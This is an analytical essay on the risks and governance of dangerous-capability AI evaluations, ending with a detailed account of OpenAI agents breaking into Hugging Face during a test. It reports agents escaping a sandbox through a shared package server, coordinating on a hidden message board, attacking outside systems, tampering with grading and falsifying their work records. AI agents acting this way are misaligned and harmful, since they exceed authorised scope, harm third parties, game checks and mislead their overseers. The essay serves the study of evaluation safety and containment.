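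The outside researchers Ho and Berg (2025) thought the decision was largely justified as a precaution, because biological tests did not strongly show that models could help amateurs build bioweapons but could not rule it out either. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* reviewed the tests of eight AI companies and found that a low score was good evidence of low risk, but a high score was ambiguous. Models had reached high scores on most of the public tests, and better evidence might require trials in a physical laboratory.

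The assumption replaced only the last and hardest test in a series, because Anthropic still had to rule out the need for protections above ASL-3. Safeguards on the public product also don't protect third parties if staff switch them off for internal work. The assumption could prevent a repeat of July 2026 only if a laboratory also treated the model as dangerous during internal use.

If the assumption is wrong, the developer adds protections it did not need. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to add moderate computing costs and occasionally to block legitimate questions. Such errors can be serious. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading American models to help them analyse the attack, the models' cyber safeguards interfered, and the staff turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Junade Ali, a cybersecurity expert, called this "deeply concerning" in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about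 models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). The American models had the ability that the safeguards were meant to guard against, but similar refusals from a model without it would have hindered the defenders just as much without protecting anyone.

Unnecessary protections can at least be removed later, whereas a model's escape with its weights may be irreversible. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust Opus 4's protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold, and it kept testing the model to find out. A developer banned from running the decisive test could not easily do the same, and might keep unnecessary protections in place for years because of a mistaken assumption.

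## The case that leaving models untested is worse

A developer that skips a hazardous test may also make the opposite mistake of assuming the model is harmless and releasing it. Defenders of dangerous-capability tests think this mistake is more likely and worse. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI testing, explains how a developer could make it in good faith. A model's abilities emerge during training rather than being built one by one by engineers, so developers can find out what the model can do only by testing it, and tests sometimes fail to reveal an ability.

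### A model that people already use

AI labs commonly let employees chat with a model as soon as training ends, and sometimes earlier. By the time ARC received GPT-4, OpenAI's staff and some customers, including Microsoft, were already using it. After the release, users would connect it to websites and other tools with nobody watching, and in March 2023 some were probably already building programs to do so.

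On this view, ARC's test added a little supervised exposure to the much larger unsupervised exposure that was coming anyway. It was also one of the few times anyone looked for signs that the model could replicate. Without such tests, people may learn that a model has this ability only after it causes harm.

A test result can also be useful before anyone decides whether to release the model. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure replication ability partly to inform security, monitoring and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. A company that knows its model can break into networks has reason to guard the weights more closely and to limit what agents used by its staff can access. It can also design better safeguards for the public version.

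ARC's team also hoped a trusted test could help with what they saw as the two most likely reasons a developer would build a catastrophic model. The developer might wrongly believe the model was safe, or it might know the risk but expect a competitor to go ahead regardless. Rival companies might agree in advance to stop if a model crossed a certain threshold, even if they would never agree to stop today. Companies that doubt the danger should be willing to make this promise, since they don't expect to have to keep it.

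### The estimates from 2023

When ARC answered critics of its GPT-4 test, it judged that the test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than deploying GPT-4, let alone training GPT-5. It thought that underestimating a model posed a much larger risk than an accident during testing, and it suspected that careful risk management could make the difference extreme.

This judgement was about one test and one planned release. ARC expected the trade-off to matter more with more intelligent models and with riskier methods such as fine-tuning.

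On LessWrong, the main defender of ARC's testing put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at around 80 per cent, but the chance that one would happen because an ARC test went wrong at far below 1 per cent. The defender thought there was a more than 1 per cent chance that the testing would avert a catastrophe, for example by warning laboratories in time for them to slow down.

If both estimates are right, the testing was clearly worth its risk. But they are guesses the defender made in an online argument, without deriving them from anything. The low estimate relied heavily on ARC's human overseer, so we can't assume it applies to the 2026 cyber evaluations, where nobody approved each step. The higher estimate depends on what laboratories do after a warning.

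Estimates of this kind also tend to come from people who like the research. One supporter of risky safety experiments acknowledged that researchers may underestimate the dangers of their own work, since they are attached to it and the least worried people are the ones who choose to do it. That supporter therefore wanted outside oversight.

### When a risky test lowers the total risk

Critics joked in 2023 that ARC's test had three possible outcomes: the model had the means to escape but did not try, it tried and the testers stopped it, or "oh". The last implies that the model escaped. Whether the test is worth running depends on how the risk of that outcome compares with the risk of the same disaster after release.

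Suppose that a model is dangerous, meaning that it could cause a catastrophe. Four probabilities then matter:

- e is the chance that the model causes a catastrophe through the test;
- D is the chance that the test detects the danger;
- S is the chance that a bad result stops the release;
- h is the chance of a catastrophe if the developer releases the model.

Without a test, the developer releases the model and the chance of a catastrophe is h. With a test, the catastrophe can happen during the test, with chance e. Otherwise the test ends safely, with chance 1 − e, but the developer may still release the model, either because the test missed the danger or because nobody acted on the result. The chance of that is 1 − DS, and the release then causes a catastrophe with chance h. The total risk with a test is therefore

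e + (1 − e)(1 − DS)h.

Testing is the safer course when this total is below h, which is true when

e < DSh / (1 − (1 − DS)h).

If, for illustration, D is 0.8 and S and h are both 0.5, the limit on e is about 0.29. A test with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would then be worth running, because it would lower the total risk from 50 per cent to 37 per cent. But if the developer is very unlikely to stop, with S at 0.05, the limit drops to about 0.04. The same test would then raise the total risk to about 53 per cent, even with the same model and containment.

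The formula leaves out the chance, p, that the model is dangerous in the first place. If a harmless model cannot cause a catastrophe in a test or after release, the risk with a test and the risk without one are both proportional to p, so p cancels when we compare them. The belief that GPT-4 was almost certainly harmless, which even the test's critic held, therefore does not by itself justify the 2023 test. A low p reduces the test's danger and the value of its warning in the same proportion. The choice depends on whether the test would detect a dangerous model and whether the developer would then stop.

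The result depends on several assumptions, and changing them can move the limit a long way:

- **Equal harm.** The formula treats a catastrophe during a test as no better or worse than one after release. An accident in a laboratory might be easier to stop because fewer copies of the model are running, but it could be worse if the testers have removed the safeguards.
- **No cost of false alarms.** A test may wrongly condemn a harmless model, and testers who raise too many false alarms may find that nobody believes the real one. Including this cost brings p back into the calculation, because false alarms happen only with harmless models.
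- **Release as the alternative.** The developer is certain to release the model if nobody tests it.

The formula also counts only catastrophes, so it would leave out the break-in at Hugging Face. A test could satisfy the inequality and still harm outsiders, who would have good reason to resent it.

### Detection, response and safeguards

D is hard to estimate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that test tasks may be too narrow, and that people outside the laboratory may find methods the testers never tried. To assess how criminals could misuse a model, testers have to be better than the criminals at finding ways to misuse it. They may have little time for this. Irregular, a security company that tests models for the leading laboratories, says in its statement *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a process involving thousands of simulations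 typically has a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours.

The example understates the value of testing because it counts a bad result as useful only if it stops the release. A developer could instead release the model with stronger safeguards. The formula still works if S is the share of the release risk that the developer's response removes. If a bad result leads the developer to add filters that halve the risk, S is 0.5 even though the release goes ahead. A high S is therefore more plausible than if every bad result had to stop the release.

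But safeguards also make release less dangerous, which weakens the case for risky tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the safeguards on the company's generally available models would have blocked the behaviour that led to its three accidents. The tests ran without those safeguards, so they exposed outsiders to behaviour that ordinary use of the public models probably would not have. If existing safeguards lowered h from 0.5 to 0.01, with D and S unchanged, the limit on e would fall from 0.29 to 0.004. The less dangerous a release seems, the safer a test has to be to be justified, so the argument should appeal most to people who are very worried about AI, as ARC's defender was.

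Defenders can reply that attackers find ways around safeguards, and that a company designing safeguards without test results may protect against the wrong things. Anthropic uses its cyber evaluations to help design its safeguards. Both are reasons to think h would be higher for an untested model than its list of protections suggests, though neither shows how much higher.

### Not releasing, or not training

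The choice between testing a model and releasing it untested leaves out the options of withholding the model or never training it. Olson made a version of this objection in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face* when she questioned whether OpenAI should build systems it could not contain.

The objection changes the example considerably. Suppose the developer has only an 80 per cent chance of releasing the model untested, but will always release it after a test that does not stop it. With the other numbers unchanged, the limit on e falls from about 0.29 to 0.14. If the chance of an untested release is 60 per cent, the limit is zero. Even a perfectly safe test would then do no good, because it would reassure the developer into releasing a dangerous model as often as it prevented such a release. If the chance is below 60 per cent, the test would make matters worse.

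When the danger is close to certain, a developer does not have to choose between running a dangerous test and releasing the model untested. A developer that is 99 per cent sure its model could cause a catastrophe should not release it, whatever one more test might show. Release is also not always the developer's decision. By July 2026, the Trump administration had cited national security to block OpenAI and Anthropic from releasing powerful new models, according to Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026).

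ARC's defender replied to all this that evaluators do not make the choice. It was not ARC's decision to train or release GPT-4, the defender argued, and anyone who thought the release was wrong should complain to OpenAI. When the critic, Dyingwithdignity1, had to say what ARC should have done, the answer repeated the earlier complaints about how ARC had tested, which did not rule out a safer test.

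The reply seems right for an outside evaluator that cannot influence the release, but it does not help a company that tests its own models. In July 2026 OpenAI trained the models, ran the evaluation and controlled what it would release, so it had all the options that ARC lacked. An outside evaluator also bears some responsibility if a developer would hesitate to release a model when it could not cite the evaluator's test.

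If only one company decides not to train models, it is unlikely to have much effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post that collected reactions to the break-in, estimated that removing any single company would slow AI development by less than 10 per cent, and might even speed it up if the company's researchers and computing power went to the leading project. The post favoured a slowdown that all the companies joined. More than 1,000 employees of leading laboratories had just signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

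This argument is a good answer to someone who wants one laboratory to give up AI research, but a poor one to someone who wants it to hold back one model or wait until its containment is better. A company can evidently pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident, but did not say whether the pause covered every model.

The hardest case for the defenders is the research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, because testing it could not make a public release safer. They can still point out that an unreleased model may do a good deal of work inside the company. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls for testing before deployment, including internal use at AI laboratories. For a prototype, h would have to represent the danger of that internal use, which the developer could reduce by not using the model.

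### Tests as evidence for lawmakers

A test can also influence lawmakers who doubt that AI could do something dangerous. Testers could have a model do it inside a sandbox and show the lawmakers the result. This would give them the kind of warning that usually comes from an accident, without the damage. Supporters of this argument concede that once lawmakers accept the danger, a further demonstration adds risk for no political benefit.

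One objection is that testers can stage a failure. They might train a weak model under a weak overseer until it learned to defeat the overseer, which would not show that a carefully trained model would do the same. An audience that noticed this might trust the testers less. Supporters reply that most AI researchers would find such an experiment compelling if the model had first behaved well for a long time, and that a weak model defeating a weak overseer poses no real danger. These replies seem to justify small experiments, but they also suggest that many demonstrations for lawmakers don't need a powerful model or an internet connection.

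The events of July 2026 partly support the argument. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, two members of Congress introduced a bipartisan bill that would require makers of the most powerful models to build in a way to shut them down. In *Accidental breach*, Blanchette attributes the bill to the incident. So a failed test got lawmakers' attention. But it was an accident with a real victim, and simulated exercises had already pointed to the same ability. Astral Codex Ten remarked that most people do not accept an obvious problem until it happens. If that is true of lawmakers, a contained demonstration may persuade fewer of them than its supporters hope.

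### The case after the accidents of 2026

People who run or study these tests still defended them after the accidents. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AFP that testing with lower guardrails was important "so that we know ahead of time what the future capabilities will be". He also thought testers should treat their environments like biocontainment laboratories, so he was not defending OpenAI's containment.

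Anthropic wrote that developers test models before release because they do not yet know what the models can do. It added that running models without the usual safeguards is safe only if the containment is good enough. OpenAI said in August that independent testing helped it understand risks before deployment, and that it wanted to keep that benefit while improving how testers worked.

Irregular went further and argued that its evaluations had uncovered widely discussed problems, which showed the need for rigorous testing. This is a weak defence of the test that went wrong. Irregular had accidentally given the models internet access and chosen a fictional company name that matched a real website. By its own account, the resulting attacks revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site was easy to exploit. The accident mostly revealed a fault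 in the testing environment, which a network check could have found without an attack on anyone.

Irregular also reported that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. That is reassuring about a single run, but it isn't an estimate of e, because none of the incidents was a catastrophe. A rate measured across the models of 2026 is also weak evidence about a future model that is much better at finding a way out.

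AISI could more credibly claim to have learned something about the models themselves. In late July 2026, agents in one of its cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. AISI called this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" before more capable models are in wide use. The test revealed a danger that AISI's own experts had underestimated, since they had not anticipated how far the agents would go.

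The test was less controlled than this defence implies. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring for the evaluation, and general security monitoring detected the activity only after it had begun. AISI had decided with earlier generations of models that the benefits of open internet access justified the risk, and it admitted that it had not revisited that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

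## The case for testing under conditions that tighten with capability

People who take the middle position in this dispute think a dangerous-capability test should go ahead only if its containment is strong enough for whatever the model might be able to do. Open internet access may have been a reasonable risk with the weaker agents that AISI tested in earlier years, and they would have allowed those tests. They would not have allowed the one in July 2026, when AISI gave much more capable agents the same access.

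Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form of such a rule. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model until they are ready. Those commitments concern developing and deploying models, but the same form can apply to a test.

Many supporters of this view run or study the tests themselves. Lohn, who compared test environments to biocontainment laboratories, wanted strict containment so that testers could keep lowering the guardrails. Dan Lahav, the head of Irregular, told AFP that the risk was manageable but that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. He called the problem "a very hard research challenge" (Khaleej Times, 24 July 2026). Three days later, Anthropic notified Irregular that Claude models had broken into real companies during Irregular's tests. Anthropic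 then argued that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

### What each condition guards against

A written risk assessment before the run should expose false assumptions. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, and neither company knew. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, recommends that testers list every tool, credential and route out of the test environment, then try those routes before the run. Anthropic also asks its partners to confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for a way around it. Testers have to repeat the assessment, since somebody may register a real website under a name that was fictional when the testers chose it.

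Approval by someone outside the test team guards against decisions driven by enthusiasm or deadlines. US agencies recommended in October 2026 that runs start only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But senior leaders may be as keen as the testers to release the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that independent evaluators working on a developer's premises could check its sandboxes and its agents' permissions. It acknowledges that developers may refuse because these details are security secrets.

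Limits on elicitation keep testers from making an agent more dangerous than the test requires. The Claude models in Anthropic's three accidents ran without classifiers but kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes tests. The newest model stopped by itself once it recognised that its target was real. That is only one case, but it suggests that testers should not remove every protection out of habit. However, limits on elicitation can also hide an ability, so it seems better to let testers remove more protections only as they strengthen containment.

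Human security testers get the owner's permission before they test a system, and the consent condition would extend that rule to everyone an agent could affect. Their contracts also require them to give notice if they come across real data, as SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* explains. Nobody can ask the whole internet for permission, so in practice the consent condition requires a closed network or a short list of addresses whose owners have agreed.

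Disclosure lets victims protect themselves and lets other testers look for the same fault. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach.

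A duty to disclose also has to specify what testers must report. Irregular's account of its accidents did not give any dates or the total number of incidents. The computer scientist Alan Woodward said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. By contrast, AISI's report on its own accident named the models, counted the incidents and gave the times of detection.

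### Stopping rules fixed in advance

A stopping rule specifies, before a test begins, what ends the test, who can end it and what has to happen before anyone restarts it. Testers who wait until a run looks worrying to discuss when to stop it will be deciding under pressure, perhaps just as the results become interesting.

Anthropic now asks evaluators to use a live monitor that has been given the permitted scope of the exercise. If the agent goes outside that scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. A good rule would also end the whole series, because other runs may share the fault. In one of Anthropic's accidents, four separate runs attacked the same real company. Unless those runs overlapped, halting the series at the first contact would have prevented the other three. AISI halted everything within an hour of its first alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days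 earlier, on 25 July.

A rule that ends a run when the agent contacts an unlisted address for any reason is easier to apply than one that ends it at any hostile act. Irregular points out that existing monitors flag most of what an agent legitimately does in a cyber evaluation, because the exercise consists of attacks. A rule against hostile acts would therefore stop nearly every run. The run should also end if the monitor fails.

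Testers may also need to pause because an agent succeeds. If an agent unexpectedly completes every separate step of replication, someone should reassess the containment before the testers run the full replication test.

No rule helps if the first forbidden action does irreversible harm or if the testers cannot stop the test. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that companies should be able to cut a model's network access by hand during risky tests (Gold, 2026, *What went wrong*).

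### Matching containment to the model

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* is the nearest published scheme for grading test containment. Its protocol classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the model can reach over a network. More capable models and higher-stakes tests need stronger isolation, but senior staff and technical leads decide case by case how strong it should be.

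AISI released the toolkit in August 2025, almost a year before its accident. All its other evaluations had fine-grained network controls, but the one that went wrong had open internet access. AISI's staff must now justify internet access each time rather than treat it as the default. This rule seems a necessary addition, since a flexible scheme can fail because of one old exception that nobody reconsiders.

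Other published scales measure slightly different things. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) has three tiers that govern who may use a model, with access narrowing as capability grows. The RAND research organisation has five security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a taxonomy that scores the strength of seven layers of a sandbox from 0, where nothing enforces the limit, to 4, where the limit is part of the structure. Such scores could help testers compare sandboxes, but someone would still have to decide what score a given model needs.

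Company policies have much the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's policy at 5 per cent for its containment thresholds. OpenAI required "sufficient" safeguards for models at its high and critical levels but had not defined the term.

The grades below are an illustration and not a published standard. They apply to a cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards.

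| | Weak model | Middling model | Highly capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected ability** | Fails most separate steps of an attack | Completes many steps and sometimes gets out of a simple sandbox | May complete whole attacks or find unknown flaws in well-defended systems |
| **Network access** | A few listed sites whose owners have agreed | None by default; listed addresses only, through a monitored gateway | None; the test computers have no physical link to other networks |
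| **Human approval** | A person approves each action that affects anything outside | Someone outside the test team approves each series and every network exception | Senior management and an outside body approve each series |
| **Monitoring** | The overseer watches, and staff read the full record afterwards | A live monitor can end the run, with a person on call | Two independent monitors, with staff on site who can disconnect the equipment |

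Only the weak model needs a person's approval for each action. METR's overseers could work that way in 2023 because the agents were slow and the runs were few. Nobody can do it for thousands of long runs, so for stronger models a person has to approve the test's design beforehand instead.

The last column would be expensive. Ji suggested that engineers might have to fly to a data centre and plug into the network there, instead of working through the cloud as usual. But under these grades, no highly capable model would have had the open access that AISI allowed, or even the limited network connection in OpenAI's July test.

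### Grading a model before the test

People who want to restrict these tests object that the scheme is circular, because testers must choose a model's column before running the test that would show which is right. If they grade a highly capable model as moderately capable, they may first learn of the mistake from an accident.

One reply is that testers can choose containment for a level of ability the model is very unlikely to exceed, without knowing exactly what it can do. Similarly, the main US biosafety manual calls for safeguards "more rigorous than needed" when there is too little data to judge the risk, according to *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*. The essay adds that it is unclear how AI laboratories would apply this principle without obstructing research on lesser-known models.

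Some of the evidence for a cautious grade, such as the computing power that goes into training, is available to the developer before any test. Future of Life Institute (2023) proposed grades based partly on this measure. In one of the upper grades, starting at 10²⁶ calculations, a national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan in advance. Computing power is a crude guide, because better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount.

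Stepwise testing gives better evidence. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends also running each test on smaller or weaker models and using the trend to forecast how a stronger model will perform. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise considers planned increases in model size and leading indicators of new abilities when timing assessments.

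Suppose three successive models completed 10, 25 and 45 per cent of the tasks in a contained escape test. The largest jump is 20 points. A cautious tester might allow for twice that and prepare containment for a model that completes 85 per cent. The containment will have been stronger than necessary if the next model completes 60 per cent, but if it completes 90 per cent, the forecast was too low, and the testers need to discover this while the model is still offline.

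The tests on the new model should therefore also proceed in steps. Testers can begin with written questions and with tasks in which another program simulates the results, then move to practical tasks on a closed network. They would consider connecting the model to any real system only after seeing those results. A surprising score at any step would raise the model's grade before the next one.

This answers much of the objection when models improve gradually. It works less well if an ability appears suddenly or a model deliberately underperforms in the early tests. A skill score also doesn't show whether an agent will ignore its limits, as AISI found in July 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results show much beyond the specific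 settings of a test. A new model should probably start in the strictest containment available and move to a looser grade only when evidence supports the move.

The strictest containment available may still be too weak. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that making computer security strong enough for containment will take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most accidents like its own, but accepts that this may not hold for stronger models. If no adequate containment exists, the middle position requires testers to wait, which for the strongest models amounts to a moratorium.

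A company under commercial pressure may find it easier to decide that its containment is adequate. Even Anthropic's conditions leave room for this, because they allow some tests to use the internet. Anthropic and the evaluator, who both want the test to happen, decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

### Independent evaluators and licences

People who defend testing worry that strict conditions would drive out everyone except the developers. A small nonprofit cannot easily pay for an isolated, staffed site. NPR reported that outside evaluators already have much less power than the companies they assess and no uniform rules to rely on. If outside evaluators drop out, developers will check their own models, and fewer people will look for abilities the developers missed.

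Matching the conditions to a model's capability addresses part of this worry, because tests of weak models stay cheap. Shared tools also help. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, replaced its own testing software with AISI's free system after a three-month trial. AISI quotes it as saying that features such as secure sandboxes "would take us months to build ourselves". Free software doesn't provide an isolated building, though. Developers could let outside evaluators use theirs, but this would make the evaluators even more dependent on the companies they were judging.

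*Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, sets out a matrix of the risks of different types of access. Rules based on such a matrix could exempt an evaluator who only sends questions to a model from the conditions meant for someone running an agent without safeguards.

Licensing would make permission to run the riskiest tests depend on an evaluator's competence and facilities. The United States has a process for selecting "trusted partners" under an executive order, but according to a critique published by FAS, a science policy organisation, there are no established criteria for who qualifies. Under the critique's proposal, the Defense Department would designate federally funded research centres as outside assessors of evaluation standards, and the standards agency NIST would publish criteria for choosing partners.

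An inspector would have to examine an evaluator's test environment before it could be licensed, and again when the environment changed, because a good reputation would not be enough. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests by Irregular, an evaluator that leading laboratories trusted. SC Media's commentary also recommends that evaluators record the configuration of every test and who approved it, so that they can trace the affected runs if a fault is found months later.

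Licensing could also leave developers relying on a few approved evaluators, so one faulty test environment would again affect several companies at once. The licences would have to cover developers as well as outside evaluators, because the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI ran itself.

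## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test

Much of the 2026 debate about dangerous tests concerns one accident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Three accounts cover it in detail. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records, and OpenAI published a technical report. OpenAI also gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and why.

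### What the test was for

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. In each task, the agent has to use one particular flaw in a target program to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

OpenAI switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the most its models could do. It also left out the standing instructions that tell its public agents to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews their riskier actions. Some agents could reason for far longer than any customer's agent can.

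These choices probably made a large difference. After the accident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computers outside its task during ExploitGym. In OpenAI's tests, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of problems, but it did not run them on these evaluations. This omission is harder to defend than switching off the classifiers, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not stop a test from measuring what a model can do.

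About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the internal research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. They did not plan this; it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

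### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and meant each to work alone in its own sandbox, with no direct access to the internet. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package server. All the agents shared this server, and it could reach the internet to download packages.

On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it was supposed to use could never reveal the flag. It had noticed other agents working on the package server and left a note there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through what the investigators call the message board.

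The agents organised themselves quickly. Some gave out assignments, and one gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. They set up mailboxes and agreed on words for claiming a job or vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. None of this worked perfectly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead.

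Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a very long run. For instance, agents near the end of their runs tried experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that the others could learn from the results.

The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server, which then passed on their requests. Next, they took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials that 14 Hugging Face users had left exposed online and posted them to the board.

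Early the next morning, an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential data. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's computers. They went from access to a single machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began.

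The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data and stored some of it in public places on Hugging Face's own site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later reconstruction of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

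Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, before anyone had halted the attack. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task, so they did not need anything from Hugging Face to pass the test. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work to see whether they had used the intended flaw.

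An agent with an impossible task could not pass that check honestly, so hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool it. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the record of their actions, and tamper with the grading. This work led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked.

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer. About 60 per cent of the agents mainly wanted to understand it, while about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work.

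Earlier accounts described the motive differently. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its models had gone to extreme lengths to obtain test solutions. Hugging Face described the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation, in a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Cheating covers both motives. The percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the agents by motive and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

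Still, the later explanation fits the agents' behaviour better, because some of them kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the correct flag. If they had only been trying to get the answer, they would have had no reason to continue.

The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test scored only the flag submitted, so they could have earned full marks with the one they had already worked out. This scoring method is also a weakness in the test, because it cannot distinguish a skilled attack from a cheat.

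Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were going beyond their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged the same problem, then wrote that the task was impossible, that its peers were doing it and that "we should continue". A few agents refused to take part. One agent with access to somebody's email account asked the board whether it could write to a researcher for access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea, saying it would manipulate a real person, although both were using a computer that agents had hacked.

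No agent in the records tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered it but decided it was not their job or that they had no way to do so.

At least 96 agents falsified the record of their work. The examples investigators found were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. But a person relying on the same record would also have been misled, which is a problem for any test whose safety depends on someone reading the logs.

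### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack before Hugging Face was involved. The first warning signs appeared during training, before the ExploitGym runs that led to the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Agents continued to do both in June |
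| 27 June | A security tool detected port scanning, in which a program searches a network for ways into other computers | Staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashed the package server, and staff found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the server, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
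| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The staff who investigated the port scanning learned that agents were using the package server as a message board. But eight days later, the leaders who handled the outage did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security flaw in one piece of software and fixed it. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the board.

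That delayed the agents only briefly. They were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. The research prototype was prepared for this because OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could use the old board and the unauthorised internet connection.

OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement, and announced it on 16 July, when it still did not know whose model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

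The alert on 19 July was about a different attack, in which agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the staff asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials and learned that it had already done so because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have traced the intrusion to OpenAI. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

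OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It also reports that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate using records of an attack it already understood, so the estimate does not show how well the monitoring would detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

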